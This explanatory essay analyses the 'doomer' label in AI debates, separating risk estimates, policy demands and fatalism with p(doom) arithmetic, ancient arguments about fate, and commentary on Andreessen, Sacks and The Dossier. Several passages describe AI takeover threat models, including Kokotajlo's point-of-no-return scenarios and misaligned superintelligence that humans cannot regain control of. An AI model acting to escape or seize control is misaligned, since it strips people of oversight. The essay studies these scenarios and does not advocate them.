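# The "doomer" label and the confusion of pessimism with fatalism in the AI debate

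## What the word "doomer" covers in arguments about AI

An "AI doomer" is, roughly, someone who expects artificial intelligence to cause human extinction or a catastrophe on that scale. Most people who use the term mean it as an insult, but they may be referring to someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, someone who wants governments to regulate AI or slow its development, or someone who thinks nobody can prevent the catastrophe. A person can hold one of these views without the others. For example, someone can want a slowdown while putting the odds of disaster fairly low, or think disaster is very likely and still work full time to prevent it.

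People have applied the label to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who supports strong regulation of AI. In a July 2025 podcast interview reported by Fortune (2025), he described his anger at hearing "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down." The charge is based on a policy he supposedly wants and includes no estimate of the danger. Asking for regulation is also hard to reconcile with despair, since a person who thought the outcome was fixed would have little reason to ask for rules that might change it.

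### Three senses and a policy demand

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an entry on a reference site that specialists and volunteers write, lists three views that can earn someone the name:

- AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifices to prevent it. Many AI researchers, engineers and policy analysts hold this view, and so do heads of AI companies. The entry points to the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in 2023.
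- AI-caused extinction is highly probable. People who believe this generally add that the attempt to avoid it will probably fail and is worth making anyway. The entry's examples are Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation he founded.
- AI-caused extinction is inevitable, and trying to prevent it is a waste of effort. "Doomer" often has this meaning in arguments about climate change. Among people worried about AI, in the entry's judgement, such fatalism is uncommon.

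That last judgement is important, but it is an informed insider's impression from a site whose contributors take AI risk seriously. They give no figures to support the word "uncommon", so the claim needs checking against surveys and the stated beliefs of the people in question.

"Plausible" and "highly probable" are both claims about likelihood and differ only in degree. "Inevitable" is a different kind of claim, about whether effort makes any difference. Amodei's case shows that the label also covers a claim missing from the list, about what governments and companies ought to do. AISafety.info does acknowledge that "doomer" tends to conflate how likely extinction is with whether to build advanced AI, which are partly separate questions.

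It is easy to find people who confuse pessimism with fatalism. In September 2026 the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a press statement, *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), which opens by announcing that AI "doomerism" is going mainstream. It was responding to the heads of major AI companies, who had sharpened their talk of danger and called for a "pause" on development. A pause is a policy proposal, so calling for one is not fatalism. Yet the group's director, Evan Greer, demands strict regulation and urges people to believe the executives when they describe their technology as dangerous. The group therefore applies the word to other people's rhetoric while agreeing with much of its content. Greer objects to trusting the industry to regulate itself.

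The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece from the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, takes this further. It divides "doomers" into a camp that wants Anthropic to control AI and a camp of "perma-moratorium doomers" who want development to stop. The camps disagree on the basic question of whether to keep building AI, but The Dossier puts them under one name because, in its view, both want to hand power over AI to a central authority. Its evidence consists largely of proposals, including MIRI's draft of an international agreement that would gather AI chips into declared facilities and monitor their use. People who had given up would not write such a draft, whatever its merits.

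Speakers can use "doomer" to attribute any of three distinct claims to a person, and they often don't specify which. The first concerns the likelihood of a catastrophe. The second concerns policy, such as whether to regulate, slow down, pause or ban AI development. The third is that the outcome is inevitable and no action will change it.

The term also has looser uses. According to AISafety.info, some people apply it to the idea that AI will doom artists to unemployment, or even that AI is doomed to remain fairly incapable. Outside AI, "doomer" can mean anyone gloomy about technology or the future in general. That description fits many "AI doomers" poorly, because they are optimistic about technological progress except in AI.

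### Where the fatalism comes from

The word predates the AI debate. By the mid-2000s, members of internet forums about peak oil, the point at which oil extraction would supposedly fail and bring down industrial society, were calling themselves doomers. Not all of them were resigned. Some prepared to live through the collapse they expected, and one, a US Army Ranger named Chris Lisle, advised his fellow doomers to adopt a positive attitude. Climate change then brought the word to a wider public. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in a *New Yorker* essay, "What If We Stopped Pretending?", that climate catastrophe could not be averted, and commentary on the essay spread the term. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, claimed in a self-published paper that a near-term breakdown of civilisation was unavoidable and that people should prepare to live with it. Readers had downloaded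 the paper more than half a million times by March 2020. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected that this framing led to the same inaction as outright denial. In the climate debate, campaigners for action often use the word against people who think it is too late, whereas in the AI debate, opponents of regulation frequently use it against people who call for regulation.

In 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan were drawing variations on Wojak, a sad-looking cartoon man, and giving them names that rhymed with "boomer". One of them, the Doomer, was a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying because he believed the world was ending and nothing he did would matter. The character spread through memes and through playlists of slowed-down, gloomy music that became popular during the Covid lockdowns. General definitions of "doomer" still reflect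 this character. They cover people with extremely pessimistic, nihilist or fatalistic views about global problems, which now include runaway AI as well as peak oil, pollution and nuclear weapons. The "or" in that definition causes confusion because the same word can describe someone who expects the worst and someone who has stopped resisting it. People who first met the word as a meme will probably picture the second.

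"Doom" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean ruin or a fate that nobody can escape. People who describe AI as doomed to remain incapable mean that the outcome is fixed, not that anyone will die. In "p(doom)", a popular shorthand in the AI debate, "doom" means ruin, without implying that it is inescapable.

### Doom as a number

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "Doom" here means ruin and does not imply fate. Someone with a p(doom) of 30% thinks the catastrophe will probably not happen.

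People trade these figures as though they all measured one thing, and often they don't. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, has given 10–20%, a figure that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports without any date by which the event would have to happen. (Hinton has also warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, so the estimate plainly hasn't led him to give up.)

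People also differ on what counts as doom, which the term "p(doom)" doesn't specify. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcast host Liron Shapira put his standard question to Prakash Narayanan, a commentator who defends AI development. Narayanan answered that his p(doom) by 2050 was "literally zero", but he also gave a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded in favour of silicon by then. A listener who counts the end of biological humanity as doom would put Narayanan's p(doom) at 5%.

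There is also no agreed number at which a person becomes a doomer. The forum writer Ruby began *Some reasons to not say doomer* believing that the word meant a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and found that their definitions differed. *Varieties of doom*, an essay by someone who used to give a rough p(doom) of 12%, says that at some point more than 10% was enough, on the reasoning that above 10% the right course of action is no longer in question. The essayist rejects this reasoning, and that seems right, because the step from a probability to a policy needs further premises, such as what a given measure would cost and whether it would work. People who talk in p(doom) figures took this step themselves, with no help from opponents of regulation.

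Most of the argument over who counts as a doomer falls between the two thresholds. Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, for example, is at or above the lower threshold but far below the higher one.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, has proposed more exact names that refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. People with a p(doom) below 2% are "AGI risk fractionalists". From about 2% to 20% they are "AGI-wary", from about 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and above 80% "AGI-grim". On this scale Hinton is AGI-wary, which sounds much milder than "doomer" and describes his estimate better. Bensinger keeps policy out of these names and suggests a separate set, including "AGI variabilists" and "AGI eventualists", for views about whether and when to build AGI.

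The bands sort people by how likely they think catastrophe is, but don't separate pessimists from fatalists. Someone at 90% who is campaigning for a treaty and someone at 90% who has given up are both "AGI-grim". AISafety.info reports that no alternative to "AI doomer" has gained traction. Another attempt to find one, by Nevin Freeman, ended with "AI prepper", which would revive the association with peak-oil survivalists.

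The words "optimist" and "pessimist" are also ambiguous. In the discussion of *What's in a name*, one participant points out that he could be called an AI optimist because he thinks a treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is quite achievable. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity and welcomes the prospect could also be called an optimist.

### Who is arguing with whom

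Safety advocates are people who think AI could cause a catastrophe and want work or rules to prevent it. They include technical researchers, campaigners, and some staff and executives of AI companies, and they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who has studied the AI safety scene in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget that some of its members consider a hostile AI takeover highly probable, while others grant only that it is possible. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* reserves "doomerism" for a particularly extreme subset of safety advocates.

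Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose measures to slow it. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as a representative of the techno-optimist and accelerationist school, and the investor Peter Thiel as a more qualified one. Some accelerationists belong to an online movement called effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". According to Kaplan, the movement's answer to the risk of extinction is to build quickly anyway, because even if humanity dies, intelligence will have advanced in the universe. A person with a high p(doom) can hold that view and would not be called a doomer.

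Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget that effective accelerationists are among the main drivers of the doomer talk. He called the word "a group signifier", meaning that using it shows which side the speaker is on. This explains some of the word's vagueness, since a word can signal membership without a clear definition. The explanation does not cover every case, however, since Fight for the Future, which campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, has no obvious place in the accelerationist camp.

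It is less clear whether anyone accepts the label. Kaplan had never heard a person in AI safety call themselves a doomer, but TechTarget says "doomerism" is sometimes a self-description. Ruby's post argues for being less attached to such labels, which suggests that some people in that circle had adopted this one.

The remaining group is critics who think AI's powers are oversold. Many care more about harms that AI already does, such as racial bias and deepfakes, and regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The linguist Emily Bender is among the best known. These critics see an important similarity between safety advocates and accelerationists, which is that both believe AI is extremely powerful. Prospect finds the line between "boosters" and "doomers" less clear than it looks for this reason. The objection is that doomers overestimate AI's power, which leaves open whether they think anyone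 can stop it.

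## Why high risk estimates, calls for regulation and fatalism are separate claims

Two probabilities are enough to separate the claims that speakers attribute to people they call "doomers". The first, p0, is the probability of an AI catastrophe without a particular effort to prevent it, such as a treaty, a licensing law or a research programme. The second, p1, is the probability with that effort. The effect of the effort is the difference, p0 − p1.

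A pessimist has a high p0. A fatalist thinks that p0 − p1 = 0, so the effort changes nothing. Someone who supports a policy must also believe that it is worth its price, because efforts cost money, time and forgone benefits. If S stands for everything a catastrophe would destroy and C for the cost of the effort, in the same units, then the effort is worth making when

(p0 − p1) × S > C

Suppose three people are considering the same treaty:

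| Person | p0 | p1 | Effect of action | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 10% of what is at stake |
| B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2% of what is at stake |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | nothing |

A is by far the most pessimistic and expects a catastrophe even with the treaty, yet has the most reason to sign it. C is the fatalist, despite thinking that humanity will more likely than not avoid a catastrophe. If an interviewer asks only for their risk estimates, A will sound hopeless and C will sound moderate.

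If the treaty costs 1% of what is at stake, A and B should both support it, even though they disagree widely about the danger. At 5%, only A should support it, and at 15%, neither should. Opposition to a policy is therefore weak evidence of what someone thinks about the risk. For example, the Dossier's complaint that safety advocates would hand power over AI to a central authority is about C, the cost.

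Risk estimates bear on policy in one way, by limiting how much prevention can be worth. An effort cannot remove more risk than there is, so the reduction, p0 − p1, can never exceed p0. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1% can reject any treaty that costs more than 0.1% of what is at stake, without having any view on whether treaties work. A high estimate does not show that prevention is worth much, because the effort may barely reduce the risk.

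### What a fatalist has to believe

In everyday use, "fatalism" means resignation in the face of events that seem inevitable, but philosophers usually mean something stronger, that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do (*Fatalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In another encyclopedia article, also titled *Fatalism*, Craig (1998) gives a sense closer to the one in the AI debate, that human choice and action have no influence on future events. Craig calls this "barely coherent" on the face of it.

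Fatalism about everything is hard to defend, since people who want tea and put the kettle on usually get tea, but it makes sense to be fatalistic about a single outcome. Nobody can stop the sun from eventually burning out, for example. A person who thinks an AI catastrophe is just as unavoidable may be wrong, but is making a factual claim that evidence can count for or against.

A fatalist about AI catastrophe must think that no available effort would make a difference. C, who is a fatalist about the treaty, would also have to give a zero for export controls, safety research, strikes by engineers and anything else that anyone could try. Thinking that one's own efforts make no difference is not enough either. A nurse in Leeds can reasonably put her personal effect at almost nothing and the effect of an agreement between the United States and China at 0.5.

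Someone who thinks an effort would backfire isn't a fatalist either. If a treaty would drive development into secret laboratories and make it more dangerous, p1 is higher than p0, and the treaty matters a great deal. Prakash Narayanan, whose p(doom) is "literally zero", must also put the effect of every preventive effort at zero, because he sees nothing to prevent. It would be odd to call him a fatalist, so the definition should require p0 to be above zero.

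The difference between p0 and p1 also has to be causal, because people can revise their estimates without changing the outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this distinction for climate change. Humanity's response has lowered the risk by keeping emissions below business as usual. Evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than people had feared also lowers the estimate, but it doesn't make the world safer. Similarly, a person whose p(doom) falls from 40% to 30% after reading a reassuring paper has learned something about the danger, but the fall doesn't show that anyone can reduce the danger.

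### What a single number leaves out

People who state a p(doom) often don't say whether the figure assumes that anyone will act. A forecast that takes everything into account has to average over both possibilities. If q is the chance that people make the effort, the overall probability is

P = q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0

An advocate might think that a treaty would cut the probability of catastrophe from 0.95 to 0.2, but see only a 1 in 10 chance that governments will sign it. The advocate's overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.875. A listener who hears "87.5%" may conclude that the advocate has given up, even though the advocate thinks that a treaty would remove 75 percentage points of risk and that the outcome therefore depends mainly on human choice. A fatalist who puts the probability at 0.875 with or without a treaty would state the same number.

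The advocate's and the fatalist's values of P differ only when q, the chance of a treaty, changes. If q rises to 0.5, the advocate's P falls to 0.575, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.275. The fatalist's P stays at 0.875 in both cases.

A low estimate can mislead in the same way. Someone might think that inaction would almost certainly be fatal (p0 = 0.95), that strict regulation would nearly remove the danger (p1 = 0.02), and that governments will very probably regulate (q = 0.9). Her P is about 0.11. That makes her only "AGI-wary" on Rob Bensinger's scale, and an opponent of regulation could cite her as someone who isn't very worried. But her P is low because she expects the regulation that the opponent wants to prevent. If q fell to 0.5, her P would rise to almost 0.49.

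Someone who gives a high p0 is pessimistic about what will happen if people do nothing, while a high P also includes a judgement about what people will do. For A, B and C, the two are the same as long as nobody expects the treaty. In general they can differ widely, so a listener has to ask which one a speaker means.

A p(doom) figure can leave several conditions unstated, including whether people act. King (2024) points out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the number can cover different time spans, and that it can also mean the probability that AI kills us shortly after someone builds AGI, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. A person who thinks that today's language models will never lead to AGI, but that AGI would be very hard to control, can honestly give a tiny figure for the next decade and a large one conditional on AGI. An argument against the tiny figure should address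 what language models can do, while an argument against the large one should address alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

Differing definitions of doom can also hide what people disagree about. A reader's comment on King's post describes two people who both expect AI to take control of the future without killing everyone. One counts this as doom and puts the probability of doom at 90%, while the other counts only extinction, puts it at 5%, and says building AI is worth the risk. They disagree about whether building AI is worth losing control of the future.

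Academic writing is no clearer. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find that both critics and proponents of the idea of existential risk use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without clearly separating them. They propose reserving "existential risk" primarily for human extinction. This would clear up the misunderstanding between the two people in the comment only if everyone adopted it.

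King wants people to drop the term "p(doom)" and describe the exact events they have in mind. *In partial defence of p(doom)* replies that the number is still a useful way to start a conversation. If a researcher at a leading AI company says less than 1%, its author concludes that the researcher probably doesn't know the arguments. If the researcher says 80%, the author moves on to what people in that position should do. That discussion would be pointless with a fatalist, so the essay assumes that someone at 80% thinks actions matter. The number alone doesn't establish this, but one could find out by asking what the researcher's figure would be if governments acted.

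### The claim that someone will build it anyway

Many frightening forecasts estimate the chance of catastrophe if a certain technology is built. Let r be the chance that someone builds superintelligence by current methods, and d the chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall chance of catastrophe is then r × d, leaving aside other routes to it.

Someone can put d at 0.95, think that no research programme will lower it in time, and still think that the overall risk can be reduced. If a treaty would lower r from 0.8 to 0.3, the overall probability would fall from 0.76 to 0.285. A doctor who says that a certain dose of poison is always lethal isn't being fatalistic about poisoning, because people can avoid taking the poison. The standard argument about misaligned superintelligence, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, has the same structure. Humans would find it virtually impossible to regain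 control once such a system began to act against them. This leaves open whether people can refrain from building it.

Development inevitability closes off that option. It is the claim that someone will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides, or in other words that r is 1 and will stay there. This is a claim about technology and competition, and it doesn't imply that the result will be bad. An accelerationist can believe it and be delighted. A safety researcher can believe it and work on bringing d down from 0.5 to 0.1. It amounts to fatalism about catastrophe only if nobody can reduce d either:

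| | People can make AI safer | Nobody can make AI safer |
|---|---|---|
| People can prevent or limit development | Research and restraint can both help | Only restraint can help |
| Someone will build it anyway | Only safety work can help | Fatalism about catastrophe |

The belief that AI development is inevitable is also a kind of fatalism, but about AI's arrival rather than catastrophe. Someone who rejects a pause because a rival would build the technology anyway is saying that the pause would not affect whether AI arrives. The same person may well dismiss the pause's supporters as gloomy fatalists, which is not strictly inconsistent, even though the critic is the one who thinks choices are useless in this case.

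A weaker form of the claim is that people can delay advanced AI but not prevent it forever, which leaves much more room for action. If safety research needs ten years and development would otherwise take five, a delay lowers d even though r is still 1 in the long run.

### "Too late" and "soon too late"

The claim that a point of no return has passed is a form of fatalism that applies only from that point on, because it means that p0 − p1 = 0 for every effort still available.

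The forecast that such a point lies ahead is instead a reason to act quickly. Suppose an advocate thinks a treaty signed this year would remove 30 percentage points of risk, one signed next year would remove 10, and one signed later would remove none. This advocate has a stronger reason to hurry than someone who thinks a treaty would still remove 30 points decades from now. Geoffrey Hinton's warning that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act is a forecast of this kind. People who hear only that it is late can mistake such a warning for a claim that it is too late to act.

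Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that this deadline is the date that matters for planning. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. In his view this could happen years before AI systems visibly hold power, and he gives three examples:

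- A company has a superhuman AI under containment, nobody knows how to align it, and competitors are about to build and release their own. There isn't enough time left to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow development down, while safety research falls behind.
- AI has become very good at persuasion and not much else, and public debate has become so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

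In all three cases, humans still run the world on the day it becomes too late. It can also become too late for purely political reasons, as it does in two of the cases.

Kokotajlo adds that the loss of influence may be gradual and may already have begun, which fits badly with the idea of a single date. If the largest achievable reduction in risk shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20 and then to 5, people can say with some justification at each stage that it is too late for most of what was once possible. His definition also refers to reducing the risk *significantly*, so the threshold can pass while smaller reductions are still possible. A person who thinks it has passed may still consider a percentage point or two worth fighting for.

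Passing the point of no return doesn't make catastrophe certain either. C, with estimates of 0.40 and 0.40, thinks that no action will help but that things will probably turn out all right. "Waiting to see what happens" would describe this position better than "doom".

### Do the reasons for pessimism also count against action?

A critic can object that these claims have common causes and so are not entirely separate. People with a high p0 usually have reasons for it, such as that alignment is extremely hard and that companies and governments are too competitive to coordinate. Those reasons also bear on p1. If alignment is that hard, more research probably won't solve it, and if coordination nearly always fails, a treaty probably will too. On this view, whatever persuades A that the danger is 95% should also make A doubt that the treaty would remove 10 points of it.

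This is partly right, but how far it holds depends on how the obstacles combine. Suppose that either a solution to alignment or an international halt would be enough to prevent the catastrophe, and that each has an independent chance of 0.1. Catastrophe then requires both to fail, so p0 = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a campaign could raise the chance of a halt to 0.5, p1 would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, a reduction in risk of 36 percentage points. Now suppose that survival requires both an alignment solution and a halt. The chance of survival is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p0 = 0.99, and the same campaign raises the chance of survival only to 0.05. Risk falls by 4 percentage points, a ninth of the reduction in the first case, even though the difficulties and the campaign are the same.

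A pessimist who wants action therefore needs to say which obstacle people can overcome. They can consistently argue that we need a treaty because alignment is hopeless, but not because everything is hopeless, since that would include the treaty.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular argument against existential risk that they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. As its name indicates, it appeals to opportunities to step in before a catastrophe. A pessimist can agree that these opportunities will exist but expect people to waste them. Like the advocate at 87.5%, this pessimist thinks action would have a large effect but assigns a low q.

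At the extreme, pessimism and fatalism are mathematically linked. Rearranging the formula for P gives p0 − p1 = (p0 − P) / q. Since p0 cannot exceed 1, the effect of action cannot exceed (1 − P) / q. For the advocate with P = 0.875 and q = 0.1, this limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out. At P = 0.99 and the same q, the treaty can reduce the risk by at most 10 percentage points. If the treaty has an even chance of happening, it can reduce the risk by at most 2. If P is exactly 1, any action with a nonzero chance of happening has no effect on the risk.

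So anyone who says that catastrophe is certain, with everything taken into account, has to be a fatalist about any effort that has some chance of being made. They can think an effort would work only if they also think there is no chance of anyone making it. But someone who makes only a conditional claim, such as "We will certainly die if someone builds this", can still think that a ban would save everyone.

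Unless extinction is certain, a small reduction in its probability is still better than none. With 8 billion people at stake, lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. But a pessimist may decide that their own work would reduce the risk too little to be worth doing, and so make the same decision as a fatalist, who thinks nothing would reduce it. For example, someone who puts the risk at 99%, and whose best idea would lower it by a thousandth of a percentage point, may sensibly decide to spend more time with their children.

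### Can despair make itself true?

Critics of pessimism also argue that gloomy forecasts bring about what they predict, and Dario Amodei has said this about the belief that doom is inevitable. If talk of an 87.5% risk discourages people and lowers q, the chance of a treaty, from 10% to 2%, the overall risk rises to 93.5%.

Forecasts about rivals can have a larger effect. For example, two AI companies might each be willing to pause if the other seems at least 60% likely to pause too. At first, each puts that likelihood at 65%, so both are about to pause. Then a respected executive announces that there is only a 30% chance that anyone will pause. Each company lowers its estimate of the other to below 60%, and both carry on. The executive's forecast turns out to be right, even though both companies had been ready to pause before hearing it.

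This is a good reason to be careful when stating forecasts in public, but it doesn't justify treating pessimism as fatalism, because it assumes that fatalism is false. If p0 and p1 are equal, q can fall to zero without changing the outcome, so despair does no harm. Critics who say that despair will lead to deaths already accept, like the advocate at 87.5%, that effort could save lives.

The link between a forecast of P = 0.875 and giving up is also psychological rather than logical. A frightening forecast can just as well raise q, as when a flood warning prompts people to leave. Experiments are needed to find out which reaction is more common with AI. Reassurance can have a similar problem. The woman who put the risk at 11% did so because she trusted governments to regulate AI, but the risk would rise if her low estimate persuaded them that regulation was unnecessary.

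A forecaster who worries that a high risk estimate will sound fatalistic doesn't have to lower it. Stating both conditional estimates helps, for example "95% if we carry on like this, 20% with a treaty". If a treaty has a 10% chance, these combine to 87.5%. The pair is as alarming as that single figure, but much less likely to be mistaken for a claim that nothing can be done.

### The idle argument

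Some people conclude, by what looks like pure logic, that effort is useless because the future is fixed. In *de Fato*, written in 44 BC, Cicero reports a version of this reasoning that the Greeks called the *argos logos*, or lazy argument. According to this argument, a sick man is fated either to recover or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero remarks that anyone who accepted this would do nothing at all for a whole lifetime.

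The argument also seems to work without fate, provided that one of the statements "you will recover" and "you will not recover" has been true from all eternity. In an AI version, either humanity will survive AI or it won't. If it will, we don't need a treaty, and if it won't, a treaty can't help. This reasoning supports idleness equally for optimists ("it will be fine, so why bother?") and pessimists ("we're finished, so why bother?"), so pessimists are not the only people at risk of it.

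Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC who believed in fate himself, answered this argument by distinguishing simple facts from compound ones. If it is a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because his doing so is part of how it happens. Cicero reports that Chrysippus called such facts "confatal", meaning that fate has settled them together. A patient's recovery and visit to the doctor may be confatal in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this reply "seems exactly right", because the patient may be going to recover *as a result of* seeing the doctor.

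The mistake is in the words "whether or not". The premise is only that there is a fact about what will happen. "Whether or not he calls a doctor" adds that the outcome would be the same either way, or in terms of probabilities that p0 = p1, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* makes the general point that truth about the future is not the same as unavoidability. Even if it is already true that AI will kill everyone, it may be true because nobody will sign a treaty that would have prevented it.

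Chrysippus's distinction also describes how fatalists and pessimists about AI differ. Fatalists treat the catastrophe as a simple fact, like Socrates's death on the appointed day, while pessimists treat it as a compound one that comes about through decisions to build, to race and to skip precautions. Logic can't settle which of them is right, so a fatalist has to show, for each kind of effort available, that it would fail.

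The reply has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the version without fate does seem to go wrong, but that it is not at all clear exactly where, and that fatalism may still cause other problems for deliberation. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism (1995)* observes that contemporary philosophers still discuss the idle argument. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism (2022)* agrees with other scholars that many of Alexander's objections to the Stoics are unconvincing, but holds that one form of his lazy argument succeeds.

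The ancient objection that applies best to AI comes from the sceptical philosopher Carneades, as reported by Cicero. Carneades argued that if earlier causes bind everything together, then nothing is in our power, including our own decisions. A patient might accept that a doctor would cure him and still be unable to do anything except stay in bed. The modern counterpart is someone who thinks a treaty would greatly reduce the risk from AI, but that competition between states and companies leaves nobody free to sign it. This person will probably sound like a fatalist, but the disagreement with them is about how governments and companies behave under pressure, and a single signed treaty would prove them wrong.

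## How accelerationists, officials and AI executives use the word

Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and The Dossier have all attacked "doomers" for wanting to do too much about AI, not for giving up. Dario Amodei comes closer to the fatalist sense, because he defines doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable, but he widens the definition in the same sentence.

### Andreessen's doomers

In June 2023 Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

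Andreessen goes through five fears about AI and uses "doomer" in connection with three of them. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity the "first and original AI doomer risk". Another "kind of doomer" worries about hate speech and misinformation, and "automation-kills-jobs doomers" expect mass unemployment. Only the first fear implies a p(doom) above zero, since someone can expect AI to spread misinformation or cause mass unemployment without expecting it to kill anyone.

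Andreessen also writes that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers", which is an accusation about their motives. He draws on an economists' account of Prohibition, in which sincere "Baptists" campaigned against alcohol while "Bootleggers" profited from the ban. In his view, anyone who receives a salary or grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a Bootlegger. A researcher could fit that description whatever their estimate of the risk, and the same suspicion would apply to a venture capitalist who invests in AI.

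He says that people who fear extinction argue that, because nobody can rule out a catastrophe, the world must accept extreme precautions, up to a ban on AI development and military air strikes on data centres. He then likens them to an apocalypse cult by inserting his own words in brackets into Wikipedia's definition of such movements. In his version, the believers think that bans and air strikes can "prevent AI", whereas fatalists would see no reason to try either.

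In October 2023 he followed this with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), a list of beliefs and enemies that uses other names in place of "doomer". He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and lists "existential risk" first among its names, ahead of "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He calls deceleration part of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and less energy. He also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that would have saved them was prevented from existing. 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, applies this charge to regulation. That is a fair guess at what he meant, but his wording doesn't cover a law that made AI safer without slowing it.

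The opponents Andreessen describes in the manifesto are miserable and resentful, so they resemble the Doomer of the 4chan meme more than the zealots of the June essay did. He still attributes a mood and a policy to them, rather than fatalism. He comes closest to accusing them of fatalism near the end, where he quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is "open, not predetermined" and that people have a duty to fight for a better one, but a campaigner for an AI treaty could quote the same lines.

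The manifesto is still in circulation. In January 2026 the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode in which the firm's two founders discuss the text.

Effective accelerationists had their own names for the same opponents. In an early statement of the movement's ideas, its pseudonymous co-founder Beff Jezos argues against "AGI alarmists" and "proponents of deceleration" (Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*). He accuses them of fear-mongering and of wanting too much regulation.

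### Sacks's "doomer cult"

In June 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's "AI czar", used the word at an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington. A few days earlier, Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Struyk (2025) reported in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears* that Sacks singled out a "doomer cult" that supports restrictive regulation, underestimates how much AI can raise economic growth and overestimates job losses. Only the label is a direct quotation. The rest is Struyk's paraphrase, but it fits what Sacks went on to say about expecting growth of 4 or 5% and no giant wave of unemployment.

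This description is about regulation and economics, and the administration had a stake in both at the time, since Trump's tax and spending bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The description is not about extinction or despair. Amodei had presented his forecast as a reason for "raising the alarm" and wanted policymakers to worry about it.

Struyk cites a Pew survey in which nearly two in three US adults said AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, so if expecting job losses makes someone a doomer, most Americans are doomers. Sacks conceded that students and workers would need retraining and that there would be "challenges". He and the people he was criticising therefore disagreed about the size of AI's effect on employment, which data will eventually settle, but the word "cult" suggests that those people wouldn't look at the data.

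### The comparison with climate warnings

A year later, in June 2026, The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom* again applied the word to forecasts of unemployment. Its main target is Senator Bernie Sanders, whose committee staff had warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had also introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres until safeguards were in place.

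The Dossier calls AI doomerism "the climate template". In its account, people prophesy imminent catastrophe, claim that only sweeping government action can prevent it, and keep making the same demands after the predicted date passes. It points to people and institutions that have warned about both climate change and AI. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, for example, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, and said that the failure to heed early warnings about climate change was a reason to think AI through.

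In the second step of the template, the alarmists think government action would work, so they are not fatalists. Climate campaigners used "doomer" against people who had given up, but The Dossier applies it to people who are campaigning.

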